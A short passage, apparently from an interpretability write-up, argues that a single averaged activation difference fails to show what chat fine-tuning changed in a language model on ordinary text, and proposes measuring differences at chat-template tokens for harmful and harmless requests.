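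Broad, chat-style fine-tuning left minimal or no readable traces, so a single average difference is not enough to show what chat-tuning changed, at least on ordinary text. This supports using dictionaries but doesn't prove they are necessary, because ordinary text lacks the template tokens where much of the chat behaviour seems to be concentrated. A fairer test of the simple method would average the differences at those tokens, separately for harmful and harmless requests.
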